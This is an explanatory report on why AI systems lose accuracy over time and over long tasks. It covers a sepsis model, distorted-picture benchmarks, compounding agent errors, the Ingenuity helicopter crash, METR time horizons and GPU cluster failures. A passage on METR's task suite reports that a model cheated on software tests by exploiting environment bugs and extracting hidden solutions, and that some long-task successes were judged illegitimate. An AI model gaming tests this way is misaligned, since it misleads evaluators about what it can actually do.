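The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures reflects a change in how sepsis was defined as well as a change of patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians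 were already recognising. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the clinician had acted.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should precede real use. It also pointed to the 183 patients, whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The argument about the threshold partly answers the criticism of the alert load, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed more than 67 per cent of cases. Local tuning might have improved the AUROC, but a higher threshold could not have, because the AUROC takes every possible threshold into account.

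The arrival of COVID-19 then changed the patient population. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, followed the daily alerts from eight weeks before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case to about six weeks after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert stayed at 9 or 10 per cent through the week of the first case, then rose to 11, 15 and 21 per cent over the next three weeks. By then the hospitals had about a third fewer patients but 43 per cent more alerts. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

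An outside shock caused the change in those alerts, and the model may not have broken down, even though a chart of the alerts would look like a sudden breakdown after a long stable period. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed attention. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

Later evaluations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reported AUROCs for the first version of the Epic sepsis model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments it caught 14.7 per cent of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes, and that 7.6 per cent of its alerts were correct.

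Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The comparison may unfairly favor the new version, because its alerts could prompt staff to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. But the number of sepsis cases did not rise after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

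Even the adjusted model behaved differently from place to place. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would have caught fewer cases, without any error message. The model performed worse at the two specialist centres, where patients had more complex conditions and sepsis often began later in the stay. It also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases occurred in that first hour with no blood count available, and the study excluded them. These evaluations show large differences between places, but none followed one unchanged model at one hospital for years, so they provide little evidence of how fast the model's accuracy declined in any of them.

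### Whether larger models hold up better

A larger model might do better than the classifier at the start of this section in two ways. If its average margin were 4 instead of 3, with the same spread, its accuracy would fall just as steeply but later, and a shift of 3 would leave it at 84 per cent instead of 50. If its average margin were 6, with twice the spread, it would start at the same 99.9 per cent as the classifier but decline half as fast.

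Recent tests of models that answer questions about pictures show neither advantage clearly. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compared nine openly available models, all given the same instructions, on two sets of questions whose pictures were distorted in 133 ways. The table shows results for three model families on the set that depends more on seeing. The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A severe drop is a loss of more than a tenth of the model's accuracy on undistorted pictures.

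| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures (per cent) | Largest drop (points) | Distortions causing a severe drop (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 30.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 29.4 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 31.7 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 33.1 | 4.5 |
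| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 33.9 | 4.5 |

A model's family made more difference than its size. On the other set of questions, which tests university-level reasoning, the largest Qwen model lost more than the smallest, up to 14.5 points against 7.4. But the pictures had improved the smallest model's score by only 7 points, compared with 17 for the largest, so the smallest had little to lose when they were distorted. None of these models is close in size to the leading commercial systems, which may behave differently.

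The same experiments show that how bad a distortion looks can be a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses, which is a problem for any curve of accuracy against distance. Mild glass blur, which would hardly bother a person, lowered the nine models' accuracy on the visual questions by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 distortions at their highest strength. Lohn's smooth curves each followed a single kind of distortion, but a system in the field can meet several kinds at once, and the one that looks worst to its operators may not be the one that lowers its accuracy most.

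Accuracy does not always reflect the loss of margin that the normal distribution predicts. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that 13 models gave to each possible answer as damage to pictures increased. Mild damage sometimes raised the number of correct answers while making the probabilities less reliable. Some models kept the right answer but with less support for it. The researchers deliberately selected pictures on which damage changed the models' predictions, so their results show that these effects occur but not how common they are.

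Researchers can test language models by asking about facts from different years. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a medical guideline had changed. Accuracy on the current recommendation fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. The researchers suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because more people have cited them.

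Accuracy on questions about news events followed a different curve. In *TiEBe* (2025), it was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022, then dropped notably for events from 2023 to 2025, around the models' cutoffs. The difference may arise because a new guideline often confirms what earlier research suggested, whereas an election result cannot appear in text written before the election. A single model can also have several partial cutoffs, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) found, because different phases of training add knowledge up to different dates.

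The wording of a question can even remove the decline. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on research papers published over 26 months. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers, but not on questions that a language model had written about the same papers. Steady accuracy on one test is therefore poor evidence that a model's knowledge is up to date.

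Larger language models tend to start with higher accuracy on recent facts, and sometimes decline more slowly. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 chose the current medical guideline about 71 per cent of the time, against 46 to 60 per cent for the small open models. Size is not the only reason for such differences. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 60 per cent and one with 14 billion scored 46, largely because the bigger one often answered "I don't know". In French trivia, *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a smaller decline on recent questions for several, but not all, of the larger models. Smaller models also refused less often in *LLMLagBench* when questioned about events after their cutoff, which makes invented answers more likely. On distorted pictures, however, the accuracy of the models tested so far falls about as steeply whatever their size.

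All these language tests compare accuracy on questions from different years at a single moment, rather than following a model through years of use. Weather forecasting comes closer to testing models in truly new conditions, because AI forecasting models learn from a few decades of past weather and a record-breaking heatwave is by definition outside that range. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which AI models mostly beat a leading physics-based model overall but lost to it on record-breaking events.

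*Beyond the record* (2026) points out that this pattern need not reflect a limit on the models' ability to extrapolate, because examining only record-breaking days can also produce it. Suppose a sound forecast gives 38 degrees, and the day is equally likely to be warmer or cooler. Days that break a record of 40 are then days on which such a forecast was too low. The more a day breaks the record, the further the forecast will tend to fall short, whether or not the model can extrapolate.

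Models that forecast probabilities allow a fairer test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) tested two of them against observations from 5,778 weather stations. Their scores for forecasting record heat three days ahead were 10 and 7 per cent better than the physics-based model's. The ranking still depended partly on which observations the researchers treated as correct.

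## How errors accumulate in robots and language-model agents

A robot's movements determine what its camera records next, and a language-model agent works from text that includes its own earlier output, so their mistakes affect their next input. These mistakes can push such a system outside its design limits even if its surroundings and workload never change.

Suppose engineers train a car to drive by imitating recordings of an expert. The expert stays near the middle of the lane, so almost every picture in the training data shows the road from there. If the car steers slightly too far left, its camera records the road from an angle that is rare in the training data. The next steering command is then more likely to be wrong and may take the car further left. The road has not changed, so the unfamiliar input comes entirely from the car's own error.

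### Why the cost can grow with the square of the number of steps

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad accumulating errors can get. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible). Suppose also that, in the situations an expert gets into, the trained policy (the rule that chooses each action) differs from the expert's choice with probability ε at every step.

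The chance that the policy makes its first mistake at any given step is at most ε. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done. Afterwards it may be in situations that its training never covered, so in the worst case it pays the full cost at that step and at every later one. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on:

extra cost ≤ εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

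If ε is 0.1 per cent, the extra cost is at most about 5 over 100 steps and about 20 over 200, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples the limit. Ross and Bagnell's own limit is εT², roughly twice as high, because they fix only the average error rate over the whole drive. All the mistakes could then fall on the first step, where each adds T to the total cost.

The total grows with the square of T if the policy never recovers from a mistake. If the car can always get back to the middle of the lane within five steps, each mistake adds at most 5 to the total, which is then roughly 5εT, or 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200. Engineers can teach a policy to recover by letting it drive during training and recording what the expert would have done in the situations it reaches.

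The formula gives an upper limit on an average, and many policies do far better. In the worst case, the share of cars in trouble rises by about ε per step. A large fleet's overall performance therefore worsens smoothly even though each car goes wrong abruptly, as with the clouded lenses.

### The last flight of Ingenuity

A robot that did not learn from an expert can also act on its own errors. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had to fly by itself because radio signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. It estimated its velocity by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. It used this estimate to control its flight, so a wrong estimate led to a wrong correction.

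Engineers designed Ingenuity's navigation system for flat ground with plenty of texture, such as pebbles, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the helicopter, had planned up to five flights in 30 days, and the system was more than good enough for those. Almost three years later, the helicopter had reached a part of Jezero Crater full of steep sand ripples with few features to track.

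There were warning signs on two earlier flights. Travis Brown, the project's chief engineer, said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, in December 2023, although its performance was still within the range of past flights. On Flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times its design value, and bounced through the sand without apparent damage.

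On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity made a short vertical hop, Flight 72, to find out where its emergency landing had left it. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres and hovered for 4.5 seconds, according to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024). It began its descent 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds after takeoff, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

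In the scenario investigators consider most likely, bad velocity estimates made the helicopter land with high sideways speed. It hit the slope of a sand ripple hard, then pitched and rolled. The sudden movement loaded the spinning blades beyond their design limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the rotor's power demand cut off communications.

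The evidence is stronger for some of these events than for others. Flight data show that the system ran short of features, and photographs show the broken blades. Investigators inferred the sideways speed from marks in the sand. They are less sure about the order of events around touchdown. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 may have played a part, in which case the blades could have broken just before landing. The team has dropped its early theory that the blades struck the ground, because all four broke at the same weak point, which suggests similar loads.

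A helicopter that has nothing to track and estimates its speed by adding up accelerometer readings can build up a large velocity error in twelve seconds. If the readings are off by a constant 0.2 metres per second squared, the estimate is wrong by 2 metres per second after 10 seconds. Ingenuity sent back too little data for investigators to reconstruct its last moments in this much detail.

After nearly three years of flying, Ingenuity went from slight difficulty to destruction within four weeks. It failed when it did because it had flown into terrain that its navigation system was not built for. Its age may have mattered only through fatigue in the blades. Its survival of the hard landing on Flight 71 made further flights seem safer than they were, just as the space shuttle's safe returns with damaged seals had done.

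### Long chains of steps in language models

The simplest model of a language-model agent treats its task as a chain of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes 100 steps with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the reliability of a single step. At even odds, H is 69 steps when p is 99 per cent and 693 when p is 99.9 per cent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which a short test might not even detect, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

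In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reliability of a step stays constant. They gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95 per cent per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy at the start was well above 95 per cent. The researchers measured each turn separately, counting an addition as correct even if the previous total was wrong, and found that accuracy fell as the run went on.

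To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong. Some of the decline came from length alone, since accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a history without errors. This effect was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 correct turns. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text plausibly, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

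Self-conditioning is a feedback loop, but it does not have to end in collapse. Suppose a model errs on 1 per cent of steps after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in the history adds half a point to that rate. Its error rate then rises towards 2 per cent and stays there, because 1 per cent plus half of 2 per cent is 2 per cent. For there to be a tipping point, each additional error would have to raise the error rate by more than the one before. The experiments show that errors in the history make further errors more likely, but they did not test whether there is a level of errors from which a model cannot recover.

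Unlike the other models, the Qwen3 models trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the software removed the reasoning from previous turns, so earlier errors had fewer ways to affect later answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped the other models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Only one family of reasoning models was tested this way, so reasoning may not prevent the problem in others.

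Reasoning also let models handle longer chains of steps in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. At 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini's about one in 540. Newer models have since replaced all three.

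Keeping a running total leaves unusually little room for error, because one wrong addition carries into every later total. An agent that writes software can run a test, find its mistake and fix it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks, including simulated household chores and online shopping, but their running-total task cannot show how often correcting mistakes would offset the effect.

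### Long contexts and a simulated business

An agent's context, the text that the model processes at each step, grows as the agent works. Hsieh and colleagues tested the effect of length in *RULER* (2024), a peer-reviewed set of tasks such as finding and combining facts scattered through a long text. Every model they tested was advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. The advertised limit was how much text a model would accept, which is a poor guide to how much it can use. Later models handle long texts much better, and the nearly perfect scores after 100 correct turns in the counting experiment suggest that length alone is no longer the main problem over runs that short.

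In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson ran agents for far longer, with each run exceeding 20 million tokens. The agents managed a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. None of these tasks is hard by itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some then got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity and rarely recovered.

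The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context filled up, which suggests that a simple shortage of memory was not the cause. They fit better with an agent acting on a false belief about a delivery, and then on the consequences of that action. The failure to recover also resembles the tipping described earlier more than anything in the counting experiment does, because a small mistake led to a lasting change in behaviour while the simulated business went on as before. But this was a small experiment with models from early 2025, so it does not establish how often current agents would fail this way.

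### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, publishes the most widely used measure of how long a task an AI agent can handle, called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

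The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon does not show that a model can work unattended for 16 hours, let alone a week.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has come. Engineers call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard. With a constant hazard, success declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

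S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80 per cent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. METR had measured an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

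METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio is 0.09. A constant hazard would have put the 80 per cent horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times the measured figure.

A ratio this low means that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and succeeds more often on long ones, than a constant hazard predicts. At 27 minutes, a constant hazard predicts 94 per cent success, but the measured figure was 80 per cent. At about 19 hours, four times the 50 per cent horizon, it predicts 6 per cent, whereas a curve of METR's type through the two measured points gives 31 per cent. The 31 per cent is an extrapolation, because METR has few tasks of that length. If the agent could do every task up to some length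 and none beyond it, the two horizons would coincide and the ratio would be 1. The measurements therefore suggest that success declines gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping suddenly at a particular length.

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ). The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives k as about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and significantly below 1 for every model. A k of 0.6 implies that the ratio of the 80% time horizon to the 50% time horizon is about 0.15. Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had a k similar to that of other models, since its unusually low ratio implied a lower one.

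Later measurements have removed much of that puzzle. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file on 6 October 2026, from which the ratios follow:

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 66 | 0.19 |
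| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 90 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 54 | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | 186 | 0.18 |

The ratio for Opus 4.5 has nearly doubled, although the model is the same. All six ratios are still below 0.32. Any of them could be quite inaccurate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 50 per cent horizon and from 27 to 170 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon.

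For anyone who needs high reliability, the shape of the curve matters more than the 50 per cent horizon. With a constant hazard, the 99 per cent horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, or roughly 4 minutes for Opus 4.5. The Weibull curve gives an even shorter 99 per cent horizon. METR's curve fits the data about equally well but gives one 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

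### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of tasks can produce a falling curve of this shape even if the hazard is constant within each task. The curve therefore does not prove that an agent becomes safer as it gets further into a task.

Suppose that, at every length, 60 per cent of tasks are of a kind for which the agent's half-life is 18 hours, and 40 per cent are of a kind for which it is 30 minutes. The average chance of success is then

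S(t) = 0.6 × 2^(−t/18) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/0.5)

with t in hours. This falls to 80 per cent at about 28 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the first measurements for Opus 4.5. Most of the early failures are on the hard tasks. By five hours, the agent fails nearly all of the hard tasks, and the successes that remain come from the easy ones, for which the curve declines slowly. An analyst who knew only the average would conclude that the hazard falls, though it does not fall in any single task.

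METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have given the same result only about 3 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the company's own research tasks. Agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling the length should have cut success from 46 to about 21 per cent. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing code to run finished models. These are the company's own estimates,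 and the longer tasks may also differ in kind from the shorter ones.

Human working time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of human time, an agent that completes 90 per cent of 2-minute tasks would complete only about 21 per cent of 30-minute ones. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small change in success rates greatly changes the estimated horizon, so any 80 per cent horizon of less than half an hour is especially unreliable.

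### Whether the risk rises within a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the horizon curve alone cannot show whether the hazard within a task is constant, falling or rising. If the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as in all six rows of the table, any of these patterns can produce a curve of METR's type, because differences between tasks can hide the pattern within them.

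Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. If a task of length t has a constant hazard h, the chance that two separate runs both succeed is

e^(−ht) × e^(−ht) = e^(−h·2t)

This is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. Because the equation holds for every h, it holds for the average over any mixture of tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. An analyst can therefore find the rate at which two runs both succeed and look up the length at which a single run succeeds equally often. The hazard falls within tasks if this length is more than 2t and rises if it is less.

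Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs. For the median frontier model, the length was about 1.3 times t in METR's older data and 1.4 times in the newer data, which suggests a rising hazard. The result was statistically significant for all five frontier models in the older data, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to fail together because of a shared equipment fault. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

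The newer data are less clear. Only three of the five models with enough runs from different batches gave a significant result. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten frontier models gave a significant result. Zhao's preprint also relies on assumptions that are untestable with these data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with task length.

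Even if the result were sound, it would have two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they go on, as they would if errors accumulated, or a four-hour task may be more than twice as hard for an agent as a two-hour one from the start. METR never observes the same task at several lengths, so its data cannot separate the two explanations. In the counting experiment, which did use the same task at several lengths, the error rate rose within a run for models that answered without reasoning first. The evidence that errors accumulate is therefore strongest for a simple artificial task and for older models, and still tentative for current agents doing realistic work.

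### The limits of METR's task suite

METR warns that the tasks behind these figures can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With so few long tasks, the horizon of about 17 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If agents failed abruptly at a longer task length, such as 40 hours, these tests could not detect it.

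Cheating has made some results almost meaningless. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The problem affects other models too. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. Some recorded successes on long tasks may therefore be failures that the automatic scoring missed.

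*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment that METR published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. An agent doing such work has no automatic way to check whether an early step was wrong, so it has less chance to correct a mistake before later steps build on it.

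## Hardware wear, maintenance and supply

An AI system can end up outside its design limits even when its inputs and tasks stay the same, because the equipment it runs on changes. Cameras get dirty, chips overheat or age, and the technicians and suppliers who keep them working may fall behind. The most detailed evidence comes from the clusters of linked computers that companies use to train and run large models, because their operators keep close records of failures.

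### How parts run down

A camera that has slipped out of alignment still takes a sharp picture, unlike one with a clouded lens, but objects appear in the wrong place. If the camera turns by one degree, an obstacle 10 metres away appears about 17 centimetres to one side. At 100 metres the error is 1.7 metres, about half the width of a traffic lane, which is enough to make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. The error grows smoothly as the mounting loosens, and realigning the camera removes all of it, just as restarting the Patriot removed its clock error.

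GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large AI systems, adjust their speed to their temperature, so heat can slow them slightly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 language models, reports that the training cluster's speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because of midday heat.

One slow GPU can slow an entire training cluster, because the GPUs exchange results after each round of calculations and all of them wait for the slowest. If one GPU out of 16,000 takes twice as long as the rest, the whole cluster may take nearly twice as long. *MCCL* (2026) describes slow GPUs as harder to deal with than outright breakdowns, because the part still works and the slowdown can last for thousands of rounds. On a 504-GPU cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), operators found the slow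 machines only when they noticed that some training sessions ran slower than others.

Training can slow down for reasons other than hardware wear. Lablup cites one study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59 per cent of large jobs were affected by slow parts and took about 35 per cent longer on average. Another study it cites found slowdowns in 42.5 per cent of jobs, but attributed them mainly to uneven division of the work.

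GPU memory has a small number of spare rows. When a row of memory cells fails, the GPU replaces it with a spare, and the user notices nothing. Once a section of memory has used up its spares, the next replacement fails and the whole GPU may need a restart. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes this mechanism on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly run out of spare rows. But one memory error on Delta lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset.

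### Failure rates in large clusters

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or once every 3.1 hours. Averaged over all the GPUs, that is one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years of running time. Meta traced 268 of the interruptions to the GPUs and their memory, or one per GPU every nine years. Other causes included software bugs (54 interruptions) and faults in network switches and cables (35).

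Somebody who owned one of these GPUs might never see it fail. But if interruptions occurred independently at the cluster's average rate, the whole job would have only about a 0.04 per cent chance, e^(−24/3.1), of running for a day without one. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times, because software handled the other restarts.

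Later records show broadly similar rates. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer Meta training job, and *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running language models on second-hand GPUs. A GPU-year in the table is one GPU running for one year. The figure for Meta's newer job assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | GPUs | Events recorded | GPU-years per event |
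|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 5.8 |
| Meta, newer job | about 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers | 9.5 |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | 4.5 |
| Second-hand GPUs | 128 | 58 incidents in a year | 2.2 |

The operators counted different things, so the table's figures can't be used to rank the clusters by quality. The second-hand cluster has the worst figure, but 50 of its 58 incidents needed no new parts. Its operators, who had stress-tested the GPUs before using them, replaced only one all year.

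New hardware can be less reliable than old hardware. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the longest failure-free run of any large job on its new processors rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July, as operators automated fault detection and isolation. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting the daily hardware failure rate from 2 to 0.1 per cent by dealing with recurring faults and excluding bad machines before training. Clusters therefore often become more reliable over months. None of these records covers one set of chips until it wears out, so they cannot show how steeply failures rise at the end.

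An average rate also hides large differences between machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. *AIReSim* (2026) describes the same pattern in other clusters and notes that operators cannot identify the bad servers in advance.

Growth in size can reduce a cluster's output sharply even if every GPU stays as reliable as before. If M is the average time between failures and R is the time it takes to recover, the share of time left for useful work is

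useful share = 1 − R/M

As a cluster grows, failures become more frequent because there are more parts to fail, and recovery takes longer because a restart has more connections to set up. Meta needed 17 seconds to set up the connections on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Its job on 32,000 GPUs did useful work 95 to 97 per cent of the time. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, so a job would do useful work 44 per cent of the time. If failures came every 10 minutes, the job would make no progress.

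The 18-minute estimate implies one failure for every 3.4 GPU-years, compared with one for every 9.5 in the smaller job, so the number of GPUs alone does not explain the more frequent failures. Better parts would help, but large clusters would still fail often. *MCCL* cites an estimate that even if each network link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably come within half an hour.

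### Silent data corruption

The interruptions in these records were visible, but a chip can also produce a wrong result without any error message, which is called silent data corruption. Radiation can flip a bit (one of the zeros and ones that represent a number), and manufacturing defects or ageing can make a circuit miscalculate. Some faults appear only at certain temperatures or workloads. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training uses hardware so intensively that it can activate defects in chips that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress tests.

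Memory chips carry extra bits that let them correct a single flipped bit and detect two. These bits do not protect against errors in calculation, which can silently corrupt results. Meta attributed 6 of its 419 Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two in its Gemini training runs. Both figures leave out cases that nobody detected.

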